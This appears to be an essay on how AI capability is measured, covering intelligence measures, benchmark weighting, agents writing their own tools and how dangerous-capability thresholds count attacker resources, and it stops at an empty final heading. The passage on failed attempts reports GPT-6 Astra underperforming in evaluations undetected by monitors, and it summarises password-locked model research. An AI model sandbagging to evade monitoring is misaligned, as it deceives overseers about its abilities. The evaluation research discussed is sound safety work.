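Success in a narrow domain adds very little to a system's score on the measure. Legg and Hutter mention IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which would have been useless if the rules of chess had changed, while Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player. Deep Blue earns almost all its reward in environments that contain ordinary chess.

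No computer can calculate $K$ exactly, so none can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly either. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) concede that building a practical test from $\Upsilon$ is not straightforward. Their prototype sampled random short programs as environments and averaged an agent's results. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

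### How the weights can favor any agent

The length of the shortest program, $K$, depends on the programming language or, in the mathematical version, on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. Changing the language changes $K$ by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages, whatever the environment. Legg and Hutter therefore thought the choice mattered little, but because $K$ is in an exponent, a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

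Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had earlier defined to get the highest possible score under a given weighting of environments. They proved that a different weighting can bring the same agent's score as close to zero as one likes, even if every environment still has a weight above zero.

The construction starts from the first action that the ideal agent takes, called $a$. It defines an environment where an agent that starts with $a$ gets a reward of 0 forever, while an agent that starts with anything else gets the maximum reward forever. Leike and Hutter call these outcomes hell and heaven. This environment gets 99.9 percent of the total weight, and all the environments share the remaining 0.1 percent in their old proportions. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the ideal agent now gets at most 0.001, and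 any agent that starts differently gets at least 0.999.

By a similar argument, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, gets very nearly the highest possible score if the weights are chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone finds a reason to prefer one universal machine over others.

One objection is that nobody would choose such strange weights. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and they look for a way to exclude them. One proposal is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody still has to choose the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice from how easily machines simulate one another, but found that no solution of that kind exists.

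The result is about an idealized measure, but benchmarks also weight their tasks. A test with 300 coding tasks and 20 medical ones gives coding fifteen times as much weight, even if its designers didn't intend it. Similarly, in Manley and Wasserman's account of fragility, whether a glass counts as fragile depends on which falls are included. A claim about success in a restricted domain is the extreme case, since it gives everything outside the domain a weight of zero.

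### Two systems and three environments

Ordinary weights can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two systems, A and B, process expense claims. Some claims arrive through software with an agent interface, some through web pages made for people, and some as scanned paper forms. A young software company has mostly the first kind, while an old city council has mostly the other two.

| Environment | A succeeds | B succeeds | Weight for the company | Weight for the council |
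|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent interface | 95% | 75% | 0.70 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Web pages | 40% | 65% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Scanned forms | 30% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Each overall score is the sum of the success rates multiplied by their weights. For the company, the scores are

$$A: 0.70(95) + 0.15(40) + 0.15(30) = 77.0$$
$$B: 0.70(75) + 0.15(65) + 0.15(60) = 71.25$$

so A is better. For the council, they are

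$$A: 0.20(95) + 0.40(40) + 0.40(30) = 47.0$$
$$B: 0.20(75) + 0.40(65) + 0.40(60) = 65.0$$

and B is better by 18 points. If web pages and scanned forms always have equal weight, the ranking changes when the agent interface handles about 58 percent of the claims.

Suppose the council then replaces most of its forms with an agent interface, so that its weights match the company's. A now ranks above B, although neither system has changed. Enveloping can therefore change a ranking as well as raise a score.

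Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A third system that succeeded on 96, 70 and 65 percent of the claims would beat both A and B under any weights, because it is better in every row. This works only with a limited list of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is ever beaten in this way when all computable environments are included, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first for the difference and punishes the second. A tester who wants a ranking that everyone must accept has to leave out most imaginable environments and hope that one system wins in all the rest.

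### How existing scales treat the surroundings

J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, is the best-known scale that explicitly mentions the surroundings. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The April 2021 edition uses the term *operational design domain* (ODD) for the conditions a system's makers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. At level 3, the system drives within its ODD, but a person must take over on request. At level 4, it does all the driving within its ODD and reaches safety by itself when something goes wrong. At level 5, it does the same without a restricted ODD.

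Floridi's airport shuttle and a taxi that drives itself through a large city in the rain could both be level 4 vehicles, though the taxi is a far greater achievement. J3016 therefore requires a level from 1 to 4 to be stated with the system's operational design domain (ODD), because the level alone doesn't describe the system properly. Advertisers tend to leave out the ODD. A manufacturer can also reach level 4 by narrowing the ODD, even to a single slow route.

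Even a level 5 self-driving car only has to handle the roads and conditions that a human driver could reasonably manage, so it may stop in a flood or a whiteout. People built those roads for human drivers, with painted lanes and signs at eye level.

J3016 levels record which parts of the driving the manufacturer designed the system to do, not how well it does them. A company that copied the scale for agents would still need a success rate for each domain to show how capable they are.

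*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023 and revised for a conference in 2024, ranks AI systems by comparing their performance with people's. *Emerging* systems equal or slightly surpass an unskilled person, *competent* ones reach the median of skilled adults, *expert* ones the 90th percentile and *virtuoso* ones the 99th. *Superhuman* systems outperform everybody. The scale rates narrow systems, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, separately from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. It classes Deep Blue as a narrow virtuoso system and SHRDLU as a narrow emerging one. A separate scale for autonomy, running from a tool to a fully independent agent, describes how people choose to use a system, and the most autonomous use is not always the best.

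This keeps a chess program from passing as a general intelligence. But to be competent in the general column, a system must reach the median on *most* cognitive tasks, so the result depends on how the testers divide up the tasks. Suppose that 50 percent success on expense claims matches the median skilled adult. System A reaches that level only in the agent interface, one of the three environments, so it fails. If the testers split the agent interface into separate tasks for travel, meals and equipment, and A does equally well on each, it reaches the median on three tasks out of five and passes.

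The other assumption concerns the help a system gets. Morris and colleagues rate a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert, for example, because its pictures are better than most people could draw. They add that it may be only competent in practice, since many users find it hard to write prompts that get the best results. The model's tier therefore depends on who writes the prompt.

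In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade an agent on four dimensions instead of giving it a single rank. They call the result its *agentic profile*. Autonomy is how far the agent can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can perceive and change its environment. Goal complexity is how intricate a goal it can pursue, for instance by dividing the goal into smaller ones. Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which it works. They profile the Go program AlphaGo, two language models and Waymo's driverless cars.

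Efficacy makes an agent's profile depend on its surroundings, because the grade depends on whether the agent acts in a simulation, through an intermediary such as a computer interface, or directly on the physical world. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it can only change the position of stones on a board. Connecting a model to a company's payment system raises its efficacy even if its parameters stay the same. A regulator would want to know about that increase, but it is not evidence that the model has become better at anything.

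### One tier, many tiers or a profile

People like a single tier for a model because it is easy to remember and compare. A newspaper can print it, and a buyer can use it to cut a list of thirty products to ten. But the tier depends on weights and supports that hardly anyone sees. A company that sells system A would choose the expense company's weights and its rivals would choose the council's, and neither would be reporting a false number.

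A single tier can avoid weights if it depends on the worst result instead of the average. Level 5 works roughly like this, since a car that can't drive in the rain doesn't qualify. By this rule, A scores 30 and B scores 60. The rule suits a system that is supposed to work anywhere. But one odd environment can determine the tier, so the list of environments matters as much as the weights did. If the list included all computable environments, every agent would score zero, because at least one of them gives zero reward whatever the agent does.

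The second option is to give each combination of model, harness and environment its own tier. This conceals the least and is the most useful to someone who uses one of those combinations. However, ten models, five harnesses and twenty environments would require a thousand ratings, and a new version of a popular harness would put many of them out of date. Testers can reduce the number by giving separate ratings only for conditions that make a difference. Liu and Han found that the choice among three good coding harnesses rarely changed success rates by much, so one rating might often cover all three. GPT-6 Astra needs at least two ratings for unfamiliar games, one for each harness in which ARC Prize reports its score.

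Separate tiers also make it tempting to choose a small domain. An agent could be "expert at expense claims submitted through an agent interface", and the council might buy it without noticing that only a fifth of its claims arrive that way. J3016 has the same weakness. The remedy is to report *coverage*, the share of the user's work that falls inside the domain. System A succeeds on 95 percent of the claims in its best environment, but those make up 20 percent of the council's total:

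$$0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.19$$

If the council restricts A to that domain, it will complete 19 percent of the claims, and people will do the rest.

A profile lies between these two. It is short enough to read at a glance and keeps different dimensions separate. But if one agent has more autonomy and another more generality, neither profile ranks higher, so a committee choosing between the agents must decide how much each dimension is worth. Leaving that decision to the committee is an advantage if it knows its own needs better than the tester does. A profile can also hide averages, because a single grade for generality doesn't show which domains an agent fails in.

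The best default is probably to report a level together with a named domain, as J3016 recommends and advertisers neglect to do, and to add a success rate for each domain. Users can then apply their own weights to the list of results. The council and the company would reach opposite conclusions from the same three rows, and both would be correct. A tier for the model alone should go only to a system that keeps its level across a broad, published list of environments, including some that nobody prepared for it.

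## Systems that build or obtain their own tools

Until now, people have done most of the work of preparing a system's environment. They built the dishwasher's box, wrote the path-finder and redesigned the expense software. An agent that can run programs can do some of this work itself by writing or downloading tools it lacks.

### What a system can do now and what it could get to

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), a paper from the evaluation organization Apollo Research, distinguishes three kinds of capability. It defines all three in terms of a system's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its environment provides, such as internet access.

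- *Contextual capabilities* are what the system could do right now, with its current affordances.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances that it could eventually make available to itself.
- *Absolute capabilities* are what it could do given any hypothetical affordances, whether or not it could ever get them.

Suppose a school asks an agent for a bar chart of last year's rainfall. The agent has the figures and an internet connection, but no charting program. It can already name the wettest month, so doing that is a contextual capability. Drawing the chart is a reachable capability, because the agent can download a free charting program and use it. If the school then cuts the connection and stops the agent from writing or installing programs, drawing the chart is no longer a reachable capability. It is still an absolute capability, because the agent would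 draw the chart if somebody supplied the program.

Let $B(A)$ be everything the system could do with a set of affordances $A$. Let $A_0$ be the set it has now, and $G$ the collection of sets it could come to have through its own actions, including $A_0$. Then

$$\underbrace{B(A_0)}_{\text{contextual}} \subseteq \underbrace{\bigcup_{A \in G} B(A)}_{\text{reachable}} \subseteq \underbrace{\bigcup_{\text{all } A} B(A)}_{\text{absolute}}$$

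Giving the system more affordances can enlarge the first two sets but not the third.

A contextual capability is close to what philosophers call a specific ability. An absolute capability is much broader than a general ability, because it allows any affordance. A model that only forwards messages to a mathematician therefore has an absolute capability to prove theorems, just as it would count as capable under Harding and Sharadin's definition.

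Reachable capabilities are more informative, because the system must be able to get the means. But "eventually" sets no limit on time or money, and an agent with a bank account might be able to hire the mathematician. A claim about what a system can reach therefore needs a budget and a list of permitted actions.

The framework is also unclear about harnesses. Sharkey and colleagues count the prompts used in scaffolding as part of the system, but they also list scaffolding among the affordances. An agent that rewrites its harness could therefore count either as a different system or as the same system with a new affordance.

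### Astra's maze solver

ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools to play TU93, an ARC-AGI-3 maze game with guards and moving patrols. Astra played in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run code. It first wrote `maze_solver.py` to plan routes, then added `combat_solver.py` for the rules of combat and `patrol_solver.py` for the patrols. It used `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what it observed. Astra made a separate set of tools for every game.

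In the hypothetical maze example, the harness supplied the path-finder and the model only had to locate the exit. Astra had to discover the game's rules before it could write a solver, so a working solver is evidence that it discovered them. ARC Prize still describes the PRO-LONG results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools", because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

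*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that records every move and the resulting board in a log file and gives the model a command line and Python. The harness doesn't tell the model to build a simulator or a solver.

Fox and colleagues measured how much these supplies matter by running an older model, GPT-5.5, on the 25 public games. When the model could only read files, it scored 23.1 percent. Text search raised the score to 27.2 percent, Python to 38.3, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2. When they wiped the model's own files at every call, which removed any tool it had saved but left the log, the score fell only to 40.7 percent. Without the log, the model scored 24.0 percent when it could keep its files and 19.9 when it couldn't. GPT-5.5 therefore gained much more from the log and the interpreter, which people had supplied, than from keeping tools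 it had written.

Saved tools can matter more in a harness designed around them. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one in which the model saves reusable routines. During the game, a separate model call rereads the record of play and revises the routines, notes and instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.54 percent on the public games in this harness and cost $774. In Hermes, another harness that lets a model run code and save skills, it scored 8.25 percent and cost $5,674. Saved routines produced 62 percent of the moves in Continual Harness, but in Hermes the model kept writing similar scripts and almost never saved them.

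The stopping rules also differed. Continual Harness stopped playing a game when a level took more than five times the human baseline, while Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 moves. This may explain some of the difference in cost, but it explains little of the difference in score, because a level that takes more than five times the baseline earns less than 4 percent. However, each harness played each game only once.

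### Better harnesses or more attempts

An agent that repeatedly revises its harness also gets more attempts at its tasks, which can raise its score even if the revisions are useless. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, controlled for this by giving the same number of rounds to methods that leave the harness unchanged. They tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table's last column gives results when the methods could check their attempts against each task's own tests.

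| Method | Use of five rounds | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | Uses only one | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | Makes five separate attempts and picks one | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | Builds each attempt on the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Harness evolution | Revises one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Harness scaling | Revises the harness separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

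Plain repetition scored higher in both columns. The last column is slightly unfair to harness evolution, because parallel sampling could submit whichever of its five attempts had passed. When harness evolution also got credit for any success in five attempts, it still scored lower, at 79.0 percent.

Wang and colleagues then revised the harness on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 percent both before and after the revisions. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but not a large one.

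The games gave a very different result. The models started with a strong harness called VISTA, with its memory features turned off. They either refined their play in the fixed harness or also revised their memory, skills and tools. Revision raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 43.3 to 77.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2 percent. When the models could revise only their memory, they scored 59.3 and 25.9 percent, so skills and tools account for more than half of each gain.

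The control for extra computation is weaker here because the limit was 2,000 game moves, and writing a tool doesn't count as a move. In five other long games, Wang and colleagues limited each run to 12 hours instead. The gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 points for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. They suggest that a command line is enough for most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks, while unfamiliar games leave more room for specialized tools.

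### Using the tools on new tasks

The tools that helped in the games were each made for one game, so those results don't show that a tool will be useful elsewhere. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from reusing their own tools in office work. Some agents had only a command line, while others also had a permanent folder for their own tools and instructions to reuse them. Across two models and two benchmarks, the second group created 75 tools and used 42 of them on later tasks, but its scores were not detectably better than the first group's.

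Tools that agents make for themselves can lower their performance. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied *skills*, folders of instructions that may also contain scripts. In three combinations of model and harness, agents that wrote skills before starting scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills. Expert-written skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong.

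Repeated revision can produce much better skills. In *Skill∞* (2026), GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7 percent of the tests on SkillsBench with automatically revised skills, compared with 56.4 percent with expert-written skills and 45.5 percent with none. *HarnessCompass* (2026) revised a harness on 50 tasks, which raised the success rate on 450 other tasks from 51.6 to 60.4 percent. An earlier version did equally well on the 50 tasks but reached only 55.8 percent on the other 450. Self-made support can therefore help with new tasks, but success on the tasks used to develop it is poor evidence that it will.

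### Whether making the tool earns full credit

A carpenter may build a jig, a guide that holds wood in place, and use it to cut a hundred identical chair legs. She still gets the credit for the legs. An agent's success with a tool it made should likewise count in full, because making the tool was the agent's own work.

This is a good argument for giving Astra more credit than a model that calls a supplied path-finder. The argument is weaker for tools that an agent obtains in other ways. Downloading a maze solver takes some skill in finding and choosing software, but the agent doesn't need to know how to solve a maze.

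Even if an agent wrote a tool itself, it may not be entitled to use it in a test. Otis, the student who smuggled cards into his chemistry exam, had written them himself, but his tutor was still right to object.

Another objection is that someone else gave the system permission to run code. By that standard, no one would get full credit for anything, since even a carpenter uses a saw she didn't make. An interpreter also contains no information about any particular game. But Python added 11.1 points to GPT-5.5's score in PRO-LONG, so a claim about capability should mention access to it. The accurate claim is that Astra can play these games with a solver it writes, provided it has somewhere to run code.

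Making a useful tool may also reveal less about a system than expected. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models revise harnesses for the same agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst revisers differed by at most 3.1 points. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 without a skill and 1.0 with one written by either itself or Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model. Both skills prescribed the same steps.

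The models differed much more in how well they used the revised harnesses. Qwen3-32B loaded the available skills only 25 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent for strong models. Writing a tool is therefore weak evidence that an agent could do the task unaided, because a model much worse at the task might have written the same tool.

### Learning a language and speaking it

Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that he had a suitable larynx and brain, but he had never learned it. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle drew a similar distinction between two kinds of potential knower. Any human is a potential knower of grammar, because humans are the kind of being that can learn it. Someone who has studied grammar is a potential knower in another sense, because they can use the knowledge at will if nothing interferes. Someone who is using it now is a knower in the fullest sense.

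Aristotle distinguished two kinds of potential knower. The first needs instruction, which changes the person, while the second only has to start using knowledge they already have. He also compared a boy who may become a general with an adult who may become one.

Robb (2020), in *Talent dispositionalism*, calls the ability to acquire another ability an *iterated* ability. A five-year-old who plays the piano at an average level may still be talented because she develops her skill unusually well, but this talent doesn't make her ready to perform in a concert.

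The difference between an agent that could write a charting program and one that has saved a working one is like the difference between somebody who could learn Finnish and somebody who speaks it, although the program may take only a minute to write and Finnish takes years to learn. Learning Finnish also changes the person, whereas writing a file leaves the model's parameters the same. If the harness deletes the file, the model is back where it started, and any other agent given a copy can draw charts too. The new ability therefore belongs to the agent together with its saved files, not to the model.

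The difference also affects success rates. Suppose an agent manages to write a working charting program in 80 percent of attempts, and draws the right chart 95 percent of the time once it has one. If it has to start from nothing and fails whenever the program doesn't work, its success rate is

$$0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$$

With the saved program, the rate is 95 percent. A school that will keep the agent's files needs that figure. A researcher who wants to know how well the agent acquires new skills, which is what Chollet meant by intelligence, should delete the files before each test.

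## What dangerous-capability thresholds should count

Dangerous-capability thresholds concern whether an agent could help a criminal, so a tester should keep the agent's saved files and add whatever else the criminal could get. Deleting the files before a test makes sense if the goal is to measure how quickly the agent learns. The documents that define the thresholds differ on how much help a tester must add.

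### Whose tools the frameworks count

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, where Critical is the top level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, and a model reaches the level by meeting either one:

- Without human intervention, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
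- Given only a high-level goal, the model can work out and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets.

OpenAI adds that the rating describes what a model can do "with the right tools and access". That wording allows for support but doesn't limit it, since the right tools could be a plain command line or a finished attack program.

Three other documents are comparable: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers revise such documents often (Anthropic has revised its policy since the version below), so the table gives the date of each version.

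| Document | Tools and harness | Elicitation effort | Whose resources set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The best harnesses available at the time | A variant of the model that hardly ever refuses, with fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the parameters | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Scaffolding that an attacker would have | Expert prompting and fine-tuning, on a model without safety training that could hide its abilities | A realistic attacker, who may have stolen the model |
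| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Suitable scaffolding and other additions | No stated minimum | People who are likely to build systems with the model |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Tools and scaffolding that fit the scenario | At least the state of the art | Relevant misusers, and also the expected users |

Google DeepMind's standard differs from the others because it covers the systems people will probably build, so it can miss an unusual one built by a determined group. The EU Code avoids this by requiring developers to match both misusers and expected users.

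OpenAI's "best available" harness may no longer be the best a month after the test. To address this, Anthropic's 2024 policy called for testers to forecast how much the results would rise with further elicitation before the next round of tests, and required a new round once six months' worth of elicitation improvements had built up.

None of these passages gives a sum of money or a number of attempts. Two developers could both test for a "realistic attacker" while one imagines a student with a monthly subscription and the other a foreign intelligence service.

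### The case for counting so much help

A buyer would find it odd to judge a product by what it does in the hands of the most resourceful stranger. The argument for judging a danger this way has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A dangerous-capability threshold is supposed to bring in safeguards before anybody does serious harm with a model.
2. Whoever wants to do the harm chooses the tools, the harness and the number of attempts, and will look for a combination that works.
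3. One combination in which the model will probably succeed is enough, however badly the model does in all the others.
4. So a model is over the threshold if success is likely in any conditions that an attacker, or the system itself, could realistically obtain.
5. So a claim that a model is below the threshold denies that success is likely in any of those conditions.

The system itself belongs in the fourth step because an agent may act without an attacker's instructions and can obtain some tools on its own, so the capabilities it can reach are relevant. OpenAI lists both misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the model as routes to harm.

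In symbols, let $c$ be a set of background conditions, including the harness, the tools, the money and any access the agent starts with. Let $p(c)$ be the chance that the model succeeds at the task under those conditions. A user does a share $w(c)$ of the work under conditions $c$ and needs an average success rate of at least $\theta$. An attacker could realistically obtain any conditions in a set $R$, and a success rate of $\delta$ is high enough to worry about. Then

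$$\text{reliable:} \quad \sum_c w(c)\,p(c) \geq \theta$$
$$\text{dangerous:} \quad p(c) \geq \delta \ \text{ for at least one } c \in R$$
$$\text{below the threshold:} \quad p(c) < \delta \ \text{ for every } c \in R$$

The reliability claim is about average performance, so one bad set of conditions barely affects it if the user rarely meets them. The danger claim depends only on the conditions in $R$ under which the system performs best. It resembles what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, with "some background conditions" narrowed to ones that somebody could actually get. They rejected that analysis because it credits a model that succeeds by accident or memory, but the theft of a company's files does the same harm whether or not the model memorized the attack. For the same reason, success with a support that would be a modification in an exam still counts toward danger if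 an attacker could get that support.

Whether a model counts as dangerous then depends almost entirely on $R$. Every model that can write a message would count as dangerous at burglary if $R$ included a professional burglar who answers its messages, while hardly any model would count as dangerous if $R$ included only the developer's own website with its filters on. The threshold also has to specify the target, because an attacker can choose the harness but can't weaken a hardened network's defenses. Attackers can look for a less protected network, but success there supports a different claim.

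### An attacker with $10,000

Suppose a threshold concerns breaking into a certain kind of well-kept office network, and the developer decides that the attackers worth worrying about can spend up to $10,000. The model is over the threshold if they would have at least an even chance of getting in once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the attackers can afford $n$ attempts, their chance is

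$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Set-up | Cost to obtain | Cost per attempt | Success per attempt | Attempts for $10,000 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window, no tools | $0 | $5 | 0% | 2,000 | 0% |
| Free public harness | $0 | $200 | 1% | 50 | 39% |
| Harness improved by a hired engineer | $6,000 | $200 | 15% | 20 | 96% |
| Specially fine-tuned copy | $60,000 | $200 | 60% | none | none |

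A tester who tried only the chat window and the public harness would report that the model was below the threshold, but with the engineer's harness it is well above. The fine-tuned copy is the most dangerous set-up, but it doesn't count because these attackers can't afford it.

The answer depends on the budget. With $7,000, the attackers can pay the engineer and make five attempts, which gives them a 56 percent chance of success. With $6,800, they can make only four attempts, and their chance is 48 percent. A report that the model becomes dangerous at around $7,000 is therefore more useful than a yes or no, and a reader who thinks the developer chose the wrong budget can still use it.

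The company that owns such a network might want to use the same agent to test its defenses, and might need it to find a way in nine times out of ten. An agent that succeeds in 15 percent of attempts is too unreliable for this, but it is still dangerous because an attacker needs only one success and can ignore the failures.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Attempts against a single network may not be, because whatever stopped one may stop them all, and a clumsy failure may alert the defenders. The assumption holds better for attackers who spread their attempts over many similar networks.

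### Why failed attempts prove so little

A tester can show that a model is over the threshold with one realistic set-up and enough runs. Showing that it is below the threshold is far harder, even within a single set-up. A model with success rate $q$ fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. For $n = 12$, this probability is above 5 percent whenever $q$ is below about 22 percent. So twelve straight failures can't confidently rule out a success rate of 20 percent, which would give an attacker about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

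Set-ups that nobody tried can matter too, and the harness experiments suggest how much. Zheng and colleagues more than tripled one model's success at repairing software just by letting it edit files directly. If the task had been dangerous, an evaluator who stopped at the first set-up would have badly underestimated the danger.

More computation can have the same effect. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in simulated company networks with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, performance was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. A score measured this way depends on the token limit as well as the model.

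A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

A model might even fail on purpose, which testers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. Fine-tuning is a partial remedy. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning the models on a few good demonstrations often restored their full ability without the password.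 They warned that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, which is likely if a model is better at the task than any person.

An attacker's options can also grow after a test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI analysis in which open models, whose parameters can be downloaded, trailed the leading closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months previously. Safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to them. If that gap holds, conditions that are out of an attacker's reach today may be within reach in months. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

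A negative result still has value, and a tester can strengthen it by giving the model more help than any attacker could get, such as inside access, hints or a deliberately weakened target. If the model still fails, it will probably fail without the help too. This assumes that the help doesn't make the model perform worse, which is usually but not always true. In SkillsBench, for example, agents did worse when they used skills they had written for themselves.

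### Acting before the proof

If it is so hard to prove that a model falls below a threshold, developers need a rule for the period when they have shown neither that it does nor that it doesn't. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. By September 1, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It released the model two days later but limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

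Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is too weak a trigger, because it would apply to almost every model and threshold. OpenAI had stronger grounds than that, since its evaluations had just shown a large jump and experts had assessed the model.

How much suspicion should be enough depends on the two possible mistakes. Let $q$ be the probability that the model is over the threshold, $H$ the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and $F$ the cost of imposing them if it isn't. Imposing safeguards is worthwhile when

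$$qH > (1-q)F$$

If the harm is a hundred times that of a false alarm, a probability of 1 percent is enough. But false alarms do some harm too. OpenAI concedes that its extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems. Attackers who use other models don't face these delays.

The burden of proof is reversed for claims of reliability. A vendor has to show that its agent processes expense claims correctly, because being unable to rule out that it does gives customers no reason to buy it.

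### When the tool is the dangerous part

Suppose the engineer's harness in the invented example included a program that does almost all of the breaking in, and the model only has to start it. The model still counts as dangerous under the definition, just as a model with a path-finder counted as able to solve mazes under Harding and Sharadin's. The developer could fairly object that its model is being blamed for what someone else's program does.

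Measuring the model's uplift gives a way to check. Researchers would need four groups of similar people with the same task. One group gets neither the tool nor the AI system, one gets the tool alone, one gets the system alone and one gets both. If $s_T$ is the success rate with the tool alone and $s_{MT}$ the rate with both, the system's uplift for people who already have the tool is

$$U = s_{MT} - s_T$$

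Here are two invented results.

| | Neither | Tool alone | System alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tool | 2% | 60% | 3% | 62% |
| Tool that is hard to use | 2% | 4% | 5% | 60% |

With the simple tool, the system adds only 2 points, so the developer's complaint is correct and a regulator should worry about the tool. With the difficult tool, the system adds 56 points, and the tool adds 55 points for people who have the system, so it makes no sense to credit the gain to only one of them.

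A threshold can be set without answering that question, because it should depend on whether safeguards on the model would prevent the harm. In the second row, they would. If the tool is already free to download, the model may be the only part that anyone can still withhold.

The second row also shows how a study can underestimate uplift. Researchers who gave neither group the tool would compare 5 percent with 2 percent and find almost no uplift. Both groups should have the tools that real attackers have.

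Criminals already combine AI models with software frameworks that security professionals designed for testing defenses, according to a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). They use cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The agency said that the weaknesses they exploit aren't new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. But the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks have changed, and an uplift study that recorded only whether people eventually succeeded would miss this. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework accounted for cost in one of its cyber thresholds, which a model reaches if it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less.

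The measure of success matters as much in biology. In a trial described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory. Only 5.2 percent of those with language models completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone, a difference well within chance. The models in both trials are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But a developer that ran only the first kind of trial would have judged the danger very differently from one that ran only the second.

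Uplift also needs a fixed baseline. If five successive models each raise novices' success by 8 points over the model before, comparing each one only with its predecessor misses the total gain of 40 points. OpenAI's April 2025 framework guards against this in its High threshold for biology by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

Uplift is a suitable measure for thresholds about how much a model helps people. OpenAI's Critical conditions are about what a model does by itself, so the matching test compares the model with a weaker one working alone in the same harness with the same tools. If the weaker model also succeeds, the tools or the target probably explain the success.

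### What Zero Energy showed about Astra

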